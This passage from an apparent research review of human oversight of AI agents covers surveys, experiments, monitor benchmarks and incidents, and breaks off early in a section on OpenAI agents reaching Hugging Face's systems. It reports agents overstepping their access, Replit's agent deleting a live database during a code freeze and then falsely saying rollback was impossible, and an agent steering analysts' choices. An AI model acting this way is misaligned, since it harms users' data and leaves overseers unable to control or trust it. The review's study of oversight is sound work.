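Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. Mitchell and colleagues, however, argue that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch an agent's errors. They recommend live judgement, the form of oversight the developers did least. The developers' reliance on later review seems reasonable for a one-minute task whose result they can discard, but it would be a poor choice for an agent that makes payments, because the money would be gone before anyone reviewed the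 result.

### Why people approve without much thought

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how software practitioners decide whether to grant an agent's requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, half of them in Sweden, and based a survey on the answers. Of the 115 people who completed the survey, 107 answered the questions about permissions. The researchers recruited through professional contacts, Reddit and other social media, so the sample may favour people with strong opinions. Respondents could choose more than one answer to many questions, so some of the percentages below overlap.

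Almost half the interviewees said they understood the agent's behaviour only partly or not at all. They could judge what it produced, but were less sure what determined when it asked permission or where their data went. In the survey, 73 per cent said they fully understood the agent's behaviour, but 62.6 per cent also said they sometimes doubted agents' accounts of what they were doing, so at least a third of the sample gave both answers. These answers are compatible, because a person can understand how a tool works in general without knowing what it has just done.

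People may also permit more than they intend. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent used that access to change other projects too, which went beyond the task. Another interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on working. Codex may have found a legitimate alternative, as agents often do after a refusal, but the interviewee couldn't tell whether the alternative respected the limits that the refusals were meant to set.

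Fewer than half of the respondents, 47.7 per cent, said they read permission requests carefully. A third skimmed them, and 20.6 per cent approved by default. The interviews suggest several reasons:

- **Speed.** One person said that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool.
- **Familiarity.** Another had worried about permissions at first, but after many similar requests "stopped caring". A third of survey respondents had become less careful over time.
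- **Deadlines.** People in a hurry approved requests so that they could finish and deliver the work.
- **Safeguards elsewhere.** Some paid less attention because the agent was running in a sandbox.

A sandbox can be a good reason to approve requests with less scrutiny, because a careless approval does little damage if the sandbox holds. A deadline doesn't make the action safer. Approval rates in usage logs combine both kinds of approval, and Salerno and colleagues warn against tools that treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. Such a tool could start granting a request automatically because its user was once in a rush.

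People also look more closely at the requests that seem most dangerous. About three-quarters of respondents did so for requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56.1 per cent said they would never grant administrator access. Two-thirds were less likely to approve a request that did not fit the task.

### Displayed reasoning

Many agents display an account of their reasoning as they work. Two-thirds of the survey respondents said they check this account or other records of the agent's activity. But 42.1 per cent sometimes stop reading the reasoning early or skip it because they are short of time, tired or faced with too much text. One interviewee felt that following it closely would turn a user who benefits from AI into "more of a maintainer of AI". Another had seen the reasoning disappear once the final answer arrived.

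Skipping the displayed text may do less harm than it seems, because the text is not necessarily the model's full reasoning. A developer in the earlier interviews estimated that an agent's explanation of its own actions was wrong about one time in ten, and said the agent sounded confident anyway. Still, a person who skips the text may miss a sign that the agent has misunderstood the task.

More text is therefore unlikely to solve the problem, although 57.9 per cent of respondents wanted permanent records of what agents had done. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools highlight important actions, unexpected behaviour and the resources an agent has used. They also suggest that permission requests state whether the user can undo the action.

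The survey respondents seem more willing to intervene than the developers interviewed a year earlier. Of the respondents, 69.2 per cent said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, although 40.2 per cent also let them run with little active monitoring. Agents may now work on longer tasks, which would give people more reason to step in. The questions also differed. Someone who stops an agent because it has taken too long may not have watched what it was doing.

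### What executives say about their agents

Unlike developers describing their own habits, executives are responsible for agents that other people run. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) worked with Oxford Economics to survey 1,754 senior leaders in 25 countries between 17 July and 19 August 2026. Of these, 148 were government officials and the rest were company executives. All their organisations already used agents and had annual revenue or a budget of at least $250 million.

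| What the leaders reported | Share | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agents make or approve material business decisions | 41% | How many decisions, and how large |
| The organisation can immediately halt an agent or revoke its access | 65% | Whether anyone has tried |
| Live monitoring covers most or all agents | 52% | Whether anyone responds to it in time |
| Monitoring, detection and recovery cover most or all agents | 6% | Whether they work |
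| At least one agent "issue or near miss" in the past year | 99% | How serious it was |

EY's figures describe large organisations that have already chosen to use agents and are further ahead with AI than most. In early 2025, *AI Adoption Research* surveyed 3,500 businesses by telephone for DSIT, the UK government's technology department. Technopolis, which helped carry out the survey, reports that only 16 per cent of the businesses used any AI technology and that agents were the least common type. Adoption has probably grown since.

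Survey results also depend heavily on wording. EY's 41 per cent figure concerns "material" decisions, such as starting a financial transaction (21 per cent) or signing a contract (19 per cent). Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) describes a survey for the software company SAS in which nearly 90 per cent of 2,700 decision-makers said agents play some decision-making role. An agent that sorts customer complaints could count in the SAS survey but not in EY's.

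The 6 per cent figure is low partly because organisations need all three capabilities to be counted. One that monitors every agent but has no way to recover from an error is excluded. If 40 per cent of organisations had each capability and the three were unrelated, only 6.4 per cent would have them all (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). EY sells consulting services, so it has an interest in making the gap look large, but the individual answers also suggest that coverage is patchy. While 62 per cent said capable human judgement covers most or all of their agents, only 23 per cent apply it consistently to every agent.

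### A near miss in almost every organisation

The 99 per cent figure is weak evidence about control, because EY included incorrect actions that were blocked before they had any effect and did not measure severity. EY counts an organisation whose payment limit stopped one wrong invoice the same as one that lost its customer database.

Nearly all large organisations would have errors to report even if their agents were fairly reliable. If an organisation's agents take 1,000 actions a year, each with a 1 in 200 chance of being wrong, the chance of a year without an error is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. More than 99 per cent of such organisations would therefore have at least one error to report, even if they blocked every one.

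IBM (2026) tried to measure severity in a survey of 2,000 senior technology executives. The executives reported an average of 54 agent incidents per organisation in the previous year, meaning unintended or harmful events that a person had to correct. Of these, 17 per cent, or about nine per organisation, were of high severity. IBM defined high severity as taking more than four hours to contain, which excludes incidents that did serious damage but were contained sooner. IBM sells AI systems and tools to govern them, and like EY it relied on what executives said.

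IBM also found that 70 per cent of the executives thought teams in their business were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track it. That makes any answer about "most or all" agents less reliable, including those in EY's survey, because an executive who doesn't know how many agents there are can't know what share of them she monitors.

### Whether anyone could stop them

Sixty-five per cent of leaders told EY they could halt an agent, but EY's report describes the controls as self-reported and says the study does not assess whether they are effective. A leader might reasonably answer yes because the product has an off button, even though a full shutdown also has to deal with credentials, other copies and work already queued elsewhere.

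People closer to the work seem less certain. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in such roles. Fifty-six per cent did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32 per cent thought they could do it within an hour, and 7 per cent said it would take longer.

The two results do not directly contradict each other. ISACA asked about AI systems in general, months before EY's survey, and did not limit its poll to large organisations that use agents. A company may have a way to halt its agents that many of its auditors have never used. ISACA sells training in AI security, so it has a reason to publicise the gap. Still, an organisation whose security staff don't know how long a shutdown takes has probably not rehearsed one.

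In the same poll, only 36 per cent of respondents said humans approve most AI-generated actions beforehand, 26 per cent said humans review selected decisions or patterns afterwards, and 20 per cent did not know how people oversee these actions.

### An academic survey of deployed agents

University researchers who asked the people who build agents have found tighter control. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of 306 practitioners, narrowed to 86 systems in use or in pilot trials, and on interviews with 20 development teams. The work took place between April and November 2025.

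In 68 per cent of the systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a human intervenes, and 74 per cent depend mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. The interviews suggest this is deliberate. Teams chose simple, restricted designs because they had trouble making agents reliable, and many released them to their own employees first, where errors did less harm and someone could check the work. An invoice agent built this way might match three or four invoices and then wait for the clerk.

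Pan and colleagues warn against treating these percentages as estimates for all agents, because they recruited partly through their own networks and describe the most advanced practice over a few months. Practice has also been changing quickly. In a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 1,100 developers and other technology professionals were questioned. SecurityBrief UK's *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (2026) reports that use of agents at work rose from 31 to 59 per cent in a year, although most organisations still limited the agents' autonomy.

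### Errors that nobody reports

Interviews are good evidence of people's habits and reasons, especially when the answers are unflattering, because a developer has little reason to make up an admission that he no longer reads permission requests. Flattering answers need more caution. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 70.1 per cent said they paid close attention to permissions but only 47.7 per cent said they read the requests carefully, so at least 22 per cent claimed close attention without claiming careful reading. Salerno and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study of code review in which developers' stated intentions differed from their behaviour.

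Like a usage log, an honest overseer's report omits the errors she missed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person gathers cues until she has enough evidence to intervene. When she doesn't intervene, she can't tell whether there was no error or she missed one. Suppose two clerks each catch ten wrong payments in a month, but the first had twelve to find and the second had a hundred. Both would truthfully report ten, although the first caught 83 per cent of the errors and the second caught 10 per cent.

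Organisations, too, can report only the errors they notice. EY found that among organisations reporting an incorrect action by an agent, 77 per cent of those with monitoring, detection and recovery had stopped every such action before it took effect, against 62 per cent of the others. The true gap could be wider, because organisations that detect errors poorly will leave out those they missed.

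## Experiments on whether overseers catch mistakes

Experimenters can plant a known number of errors in a bot's work and count how many of them people catch, which isn't possible with usage logs or surveys. Many of these experiments bear on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 idea about the ironies of automation. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline, so the operator is least prepared to step in when stepping in is most needed.

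### The irony of automation

A clerk who pays every invoice herself learns what each supplier usually charges and handles a few odd cases every week. After her company installs an agent, she sees only the cases it can't settle. These are harder than average, and she has less practice handling them.

Automation bias and complacency could both make an overseer worse at catching an agent's mistakes. Automation bias may lead her to accept the agent's label of "verified" on a supplier's new bank details without phoning the supplier. Complacency means that people monitor a system less closely after it has worked well for a while.

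She may also lose situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will follow. With the invoice agent, she would need to notice that a payment went to a new account, understand that the email about the account could be a forgery, and anticipate that next month's payments will go there too. Someone who has only been receiving summaries may fail at any of these.

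These mechanisms work at different speeds. A person can defer to a wrong output in her first minute with an agent, but losing a skill would probably take months or years. An experiment that lasts an hour or two can therefore test whether people defer and lose track, but not whether supervising agents makes them worse at supervising.

### Planting defects in an agent's code

For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Some said they deliberately checked unimportant work less carefully. Others realised they had stopped checking only when something visibly went wrong, as when an AI cited an article that didn't exist. The researchers therefore designed an experiment to compare obvious errors with subtle ones.

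The 36 participants were 19 to 35 years old and knew at least the basics of the programming language Python. Six rated themselves beginners, 23 intermediate and seven advanced. Each completed six short tasks in which a coding agent wrote a single function, such as one that merges overlapping bookings. Participants could read and change the code, try it on their own examples and question the agent. Before handing in the code, they had to run a set of ready-made checks and pass them. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

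The agent's first version of the code came in three kinds:

- **Correct:** the code met the requirements and passed the checks.
- **Silently wrong:** the code broke a requirement but still passed.
- **Visibly wrong:** the code failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem.

Each participant had one task of each kind in each of two rounds, and saw the results of the first round before starting the second.

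In one task, the function had to add up a member's approved charges and subtract any refunds. The silently wrong version ignored refunds. If a member paid $50 and got $50 back, the balance should have been zero, but the code returned $50. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this error. The participant had to test a charge with an equal refund or spot the fault in the code.

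### Three measures of oversight

Dissanayake and colleagues measured oversight in three ways, because a person can feel careful or look busy without finding anything.

| Measure | What it captures | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived oversight | How carefully and successfully people think they checked | Ratings from 1 to 5 for confidence and thoroughness |
| Behavioural oversight | Visible attempts to get evidence beyond the agent's first output | Reading code, reopening the requirements, running tests, questioning the agent |
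| Effective oversight | Whether people found and fixed the planted defect | Resolved or unresolved |

Participants resolved the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 per cent. (One of the 72 planned tasks produced no usable result.) They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 unresolved tasks, or 79 per cent. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a manager would have learned very little by asking these programmers whether they were sure.

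Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing the same person's work on different tasks. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect. People who rated themselves higher than others did not tend to check more.

Neither eye movements nor heart activity reliably distinguished success from failure. Time was a better indicator, as participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. They also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. But the longer time includes repairing the code after finding the fault, so it doesn't follow that five more minutes would have helped the people who missed it.

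### Where the checking went wrong

Nearly everybody did some checking. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond the required checks. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Did extra checks too general to target a particular risk | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and did not recognise it | 5 |
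| Recognised the defect but did not fix it successfully | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a relevant test | 26 |
| Fixed the defect in another way | 2 |

The first two rows account for 29 of the 43 failures. Many of these participants had been active, for instance by telling the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. Such a request would count as oversight in an activity log, but it leaves the agent to judge its own work.

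Participants caught 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They did extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but in the second they understood the evidence better and more often recognised the defect. One said that failing a task he thought he had done well made him suspect a trap. Feedback may therefore have helped, but practice may have too. Participants' average confidence barely changed.

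Programming skill also helped. Beginners resolved 16.7 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1 per cent and advanced programmers 57.1 per cent. These rates are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no detectable difference, although usage records show that experienced users interrupt agents more often. For this kind of check, subject knowledge seems to matter more than familiarity with the tool.

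The overall rate of 39 per cent depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants caught the refund error in nine of 12 tasks, but only one of 12 caught an error that merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at ten and another starting at ten, into a single booking.

It is also unclear whether people would catch more or fewer mistakes at work. One participant said the tasks felt unimportant and that he would check more when the stakes were high. But two-thirds of the agent's first versions were wrong, and people have less reason to stay alert when their agent is nearly always right. A real project also has far more code to check than a single function.

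### After a visible failure

If complacency causes missed errors, an obvious failure should make people more careful for a while. Dissanayake and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing results across task orders. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50 per cent) that came immediately after a visible one, compared with one of 11 (9.1 per cent) when one correct task came in between.

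A single success may therefore have been enough to restore people's trust. But the 9.1 per cent comes from only six people. If two more of their 11 attempts had succeeded, the rate would have been 27 per cent. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for task difficulty, but they call the result suggestive and say it does not establish how long renewed attention lasts.

The published figures also seem to be off by one. The paper says participants resolved 40 per cent of the silent defects that came after a visible failure, which is 14 of 35, but the two groups add up to 13. If the missing success belongs to the group of six, that group's rate doubles to 18 per cent. Participants resolved 39 per cent of the silent defects that came before a visible failure, so visible failures did not improve detection overall. A company should not assume that one alarming mistake will keep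 its staff vigilant, but it has little evidence of how quickly the effect wears off.

### Analysts who follow the agent's preference

Unlike silent defects, many decisions that people make with an agent have no correct answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) starts from the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 analysts who specialise in causal inference, which means using data to work out what causes what.

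The analysts had to evaluate an advisory service for farmers in a fictional cooperative and recommend expanding or ending it. They made four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. They had to choose whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs, how to compare farms, which farms to include, and how to weight the data (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*).

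For each decision and for the final recommendation, the researchers randomly assigned the agent, Claude Code, one option to prefer. The agent made the best honest case for that option. The researchers instructed it not to misrepresent the data and to change its position if the evidence contradicted the preference. Nobody told the analysts that the agent had been assigned preferences.

Analysts chose the agent's preferred method 86 per cent of the time. Because that preference was assigned at random, they would have agreed with the agent about 50 per cent of the time if it had no influence. Agreement ranged from 81 per cent on which farms to include to 92 per cent on how to measure productivity, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a news report on the experiment.

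The 86 per cent is not an error rate, because both options were defensible and an analyst with no strong view may reasonably accept a suggestion and spend her time elsewhere. Analysts who had already taken a side provide better evidence of the agent's influence. The news agency Mediafax reports that they switched in 60 per cent of cases when the agent suggested the other option, and in 6 per cent when it suggested the one they had chosen.

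It was also reasonable for the analyst to change her mind after hearing a good argument. But somebody else's coin toss had decided which argument she would hear, and there was a respectable case for the option she abandoned.

### How a formal decision-maker can lose influence

The agent's effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. When the agent favoured expansion, 54 per cent of analysts recommended it, compared with 36 per cent when the agent favoured ending the service. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the difference at 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur in about 7 per cent of such experiments if the agent's preference had no effect.

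However, the agent could influence the recommendation through the earlier choices. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of roughly 3 to 4 per cent before it would expand the service. Suppose the service raised crop yield per hectare by 5 per cent and operating costs by 4 per cent. Yield per dollar would rise by only about 1 per cent (1.05 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 1.01). The agent could therefore steer the analyst towards expansion by persuading her to measure yield per hectare, or away from it by persuading her to use yield per dollar. In both cases, she would apply the board's rule correctly and sign the recommendation herself.

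An exploratory analysis suggests that this happened. Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82 per cent of the final recommendations using only the agent's four assigned preferences on method. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time. The finding needs replicating because the researchers did not preregister this analysis, but it fits the way the decisions build on one another.

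An overseer who gives final approval may therefore have less control than she appears to. By the time she decides, the agent has chosen what to mention, which option to argue for and which figures to show her. Mitchell and colleagues describe anchoring bias, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. An invoice agent could trigger this bias by opening its summary with "recommended for payment".

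The agent's influence was hard to detect afterwards. Analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 per cent rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. In justifying their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. An auditor who relied on their explanations would find sensible reasons but usually no sign that they came from the agent.

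### Expertise and its limits

凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another news report, says that neither research experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence on the analysts. Programming skill, by contrast, helped people find silent defects. The two results probably differ because an expert can recognise that a refund calculation is wrong, but may know only that both ways of measuring productivity are acceptable.

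Some evidence also suggests that expertise protects people from AI advice. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on investment advice, 152 people with less investment experience moved further towards the AI's recommendation than 88 more experienced people. That comparison was exploratory, the participants rated their own experience, and the AI only gave advice rather than carrying out a task. It doesn't refute the result for analysts, but it suggests that it is premature to claim that experts in general are as easy to influence as less experienced people.

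The analyst experiment covered one task, one profession and one model. The researchers strengthened the agent's preferences to make the effect measurable, so an ordinary agent may push less hard for what it prefers. Anthropic makes the agent, so it had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate this result.

The experiment also doesn't show that the analysts would have done better alone. Mediafax reports that 11 others chose to work without the agent. Six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used it, and their median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used it. The agent may not explain these differences, because the 11 chose their own group and had less experience on average. But if a company banned agents to protect its experts' independence, their work might be less accurate, even if it was more independent.

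Two teams that check each other's work are also less independent if both accept the same model's preferences. The researchers suggest that an agent could present the best case for both options or ask for the expert's view before giving its own. Organisations could also reserve some decisions for people. These ideas are sensible, but the experiment did not test them.

### Better displays of what an agent did

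Other researchers have tested aids for overseers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, run by February 2026, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent uses a web browser for its user. The system records the agent's steps in text and screenshots.

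In the first study, people used the existing display while running several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it, and only three of those users noticed. Another person ended up with extra food in an online order after he believed the agent's record, which listed three items, when the shopping basket held two.

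The researchers then tried three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the steps, a written summary linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements along with the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged whether finished answers were correct:

| Display | Wrong answers identified | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
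| Summary with citations | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

Each display came with different tasks, so easier questions may account for some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. This mistake can be easier to make with a flowchart, because the sequence of steps may look sensible even if the agent carried one of them out badly.

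In the final study, the researchers added the specification to the full record, linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant evidence, and compared this version with the existing display. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each version, and half the answers were wrong.

Accuracy rose from 73 to 77 per cent with the new display, which is two more correct judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that people rejected two fewer right answers but caught no more errors, accepting 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display.

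People who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, down from 271 with the old. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.82 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.64. These people should worry an overseer's manager most, since they have less reason to look again.

The green ticks beside completed requirements may explain some of this confidence. If the agent's record incorrectly listed a requirement as met, the new display repeated the error and added a tick. With only 12 people, the study can't rule out a useful improvement in accuracy or a harmful effect, but it does show why users' confidence is a poor way to judge an oversight tool.

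### Pointing out consequential choices

Instead of giving the overseer a better record to search, a second model could search it for her. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark for such monitors, published in October 2026. A monitor has to find decisions that a user should verify and point to the evidence. The benchmark has three parts:

- **SpecGAP** removes requirements from a project's documents but leaves the corresponding behaviour in the code. The monitor must notice that the code settles questions the documents no longer address, such as how to score unanswered questions in a test.
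- **SilentSwap** makes 500 changes to code that conflict with its documents, while all existing tests still pass. For example, a program that should accept only exact answers might now accept answers with a similar meaning.
- **FeedbackTrace** uses 100 records of real programming sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees only what happened before the objection and must identify the decision that caused it.

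The middle test closely resembles the silent-defect experiment, except that models do the checking. Sun and colleagues counted a change as silent only if the existing tests passed before and after it, and a new test designed to reveal the difference passed before and failed after.

They also developed a method called an evidence-grounded behaviour graph. Ordinary software, without a language model, links each action in the agent's record to what prompted it and what followed, and groups related actions together. The monitor then reads this organised version, which links to the original evidence. For the code in the other two tests, the method does something similar with conditions, operations and results.

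Sun and colleagues tested eight models with and without the graph, comparing nine scores for each. The graph improved 67 of the 72 results, left one unchanged and worsened four. On FeedbackTrace, Claude Sonnet 5's score for identifying the decision rose from 0.378 to 0.480, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 0.480 to 0.493. The graph helped weaker monitors catch up, but the best score by any model rose only from 0.513 to 0.518, far below a perfect score of 1.

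The benchmark measures whether a model finds an agent's decisions, such as "the agent treated the extra $40 as a delivery charge". An invoice agent's overseer might welcome that warning and could judge in seconds whether the decision was right, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether a person reads the warning, understands it and makes a better choice. Sun and colleagues give five worked cases using researchers' tasks, which illustrate how the method could help but don't test it against working without a monitor.

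FeedbackTrace also includes only decisions that users noticed and objected to, because the researchers needed an objection to locate the problem. It therefore leaves out the decisions nobody noticed, which are the ones an overseer most needs help with. A monitor also selects what a person sees, so it could steer her as the analysts' agent did. If it flags three harmless choices and misses the forged bank details, she may approve the payment more confidently than she would have without it.

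### Whether agents degrade their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing today's agents "degrades the overseer". Reliable oversight requires attention, critical thinking and knowledge of the subject, and they think prolonged use of agents weakens all three.

They argue that an agent produces more plans, tool calls and explanations than its user can follow while also doing her own work. She starts to approve requests by habit and take shortcuts. Because the agent now does the difficult parts, she gets less practice and becomes less able to judge its work. Developers may then train future models on her careless approvals, so poor oversight could also make the agents worse.

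The evidence is not equally direct for each step:

| Claim | Main support | Evidence from agents? |
|---|---|---|
| People approve by habit | Users' and companies' accounts of approval fatigue | Yes, though much of it is self-reported |
| People use unreliable shortcuts | Interviews with developers who use coding agents | Yes, on what people say they do |
| People lose track of the system | Research on automation, with some developers' accounts | Partly |
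| Long use weakens skill and judgement | Studies of automation and other AI tools, including one on essay writing | Very little |
| Poor oversight leads to worse training | Reasoning about how developers use human feedback | No direct measurement |

The experiments described above strengthen the second and third claims. Programmers did generic checks and missed defects in front of them, and analysts adopted preferences without acknowledging where they came from. These results are direct evidence that people oversee agents badly under some conditions. They don't show that using agents caused a decline, because nobody tested the same people before they used agents and again after months of use.

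Some of the silent-defect results seem to count against a simple version of the argument. Participants found more defects in the second round, and those with more experience of agents did no worse. But practice over one session can hide a slow loss of skill, and frequent users may differ in ways that offset it. An experiment with 36 participants could also easily miss a modest decline. One person in the earlier interviews did say "my coding skills are getting rusty" because AI now generated all the code. This is a plausible example of the irony, though it comes from a single user.

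The case that a loss of skill would matter is stronger. Better programmers found more of the silent defects, and Anthropic's economic research found that people with more knowledge of the subject succeeded more often in coding-agent sessions, although the gap between intermediate and expert users was modest. Researchers lack evidence that supervising agents erodes this knowledge faster than people replace it by learning new things.

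Mitchell and colleagues propose "cognitive scaffolding" to prevent the decline. Developers would add pauses at important decisions and displays that help an overseer regain her understanding. Employers would teach staff to recognise fatigue, rotate them between jobs and have them keep practising the underlying work. Practice is worthwhile even if the wider argument remains unsettled, because a clerk who sometimes processes invoices herself will probably understand the agent's odd cases better, and she can do the job when the agent is off.

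The case for better displays is weaker, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues carefully designed one and it increased users' confidence in wrong answers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend live human judgement, but this also requires the kind of attention they say automation reduces, while payment limits and restricted permissions don't depend on that attention.

A direct test of the argument would take months. An employer could randomly assign new accounts staff to process invoices themselves or supervise an agent, then test both groups on the same genuine and forged invoices after six months and again after a year. If the supervisors caught fewer forgeries, and the gap grew, that would be evidence that overseeing the agent had kept them from learning to spot forgeries. A third group that supervised the agent but processed invoices by hand one day a week would show whether that much practice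 is enough to prevent the problem.

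## Incidents in which control failed or held

After a bot causes serious damage, investigators can sometimes establish when the first warning came, when somebody understood it and how long it took to stop the bot. Four cases are documented well enough to compare. They involve a trading script in 2012, a programming agent in 2025 and two sets of agents that OpenAI was running internally in 2026.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

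Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its software made millions of unintended trades. The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of its findings.

One of Knight's programs took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges. A function called Power Peg had once done part of this work, and a counter stopped it when a customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

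In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copying the new code to the eight servers missed one. Nobody checked the technician's work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to do so.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

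Knight could have prevented this. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so they had almost an hour and a half to investigate. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Senior staff noticed something wrong at the opening, when they saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring tool didn't display the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the trades had come from. While the program was still trading, technicians tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then started running Power Peg too.

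Knight had no procedure that told staff when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. It had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, or about $148 million a minute. If they built up evenly in that account, a working $2 million limit would have stopped the program in about one second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies elsewhere.

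In October 2013 the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle charges under its rule on brokers' access to markets. The order names only the company as the offender, and no individual employee. It also describes how Knight lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. The firm fixed that system without asking whether its other programs could also send bad orders.

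Power Peg was a scripted bot, so a programmer could have predicted what it would do without its counter. But nobody at Knight knew that the old code was still on the eighth server. The SEC says a simple double-check could have prevented the disaster.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

Replit lets people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had spent nine days building an app with Replit when the agent deleted the app's live database. According to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, the database held records on 1,206 executives and almost as many companies.

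Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change a running system, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. But the instruction was only text in a prompt. The agent still had permission to alter the database, and Replit used the same database for testing and live data. Lemkin had not realised this. He could presumably have closed the tool, but he could not keep working with the agent while blocking its changes.

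The agent then falsely told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier saved state, was impossible. LatestLY's *Replit AI goes rogue* (2025) reprints Lemkin's posts from 18 July, in which he reported the deletion and then announced that the rollback had worked. SaaStr adds that the agent lacked access to Replit's documentation on backups, which may explain the error. In Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), Lemkin said that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

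Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable. He offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation, NDTV (2025) reported. The company began to separate test databases from live ones, made it easier to restore earlier versions, and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing anything. In Replit's current documentation, *Production databases* says each published app now gets its own live database. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* says saved versions include any connected databases.

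Separating the databases protects live data even when the agent ignores an instruction, and SaaStr thinks it would have prevented the deletion. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode can enforce a code freeze, and says that no such service has solved this problem. Replit therefore improved the user's control most by changing what the agent could access.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing exceeded their limits and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had given them difficult cybersecurity tasks and, to measure what they could do, ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have.

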